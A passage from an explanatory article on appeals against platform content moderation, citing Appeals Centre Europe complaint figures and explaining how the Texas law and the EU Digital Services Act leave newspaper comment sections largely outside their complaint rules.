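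One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 complaints between April 2025 and March 2026. Courthouse News reports that independent reviewers often overturned platforms' decisions, and that platforms had deleted legitimate posts and left up hateful ones. People choose which cases to bring, so these results don't show how often platforms are wrong overall.

Neither law offers much help to someone whose comment is removed from a newspaper's website. The Texas law exempts sites that mainly publish their own material and have comments only as an extra. The Digital Services Act lists an online newspaper's comment section as an example of a feature that can fall outside its rules for platforms, including the duty to hear complaints.
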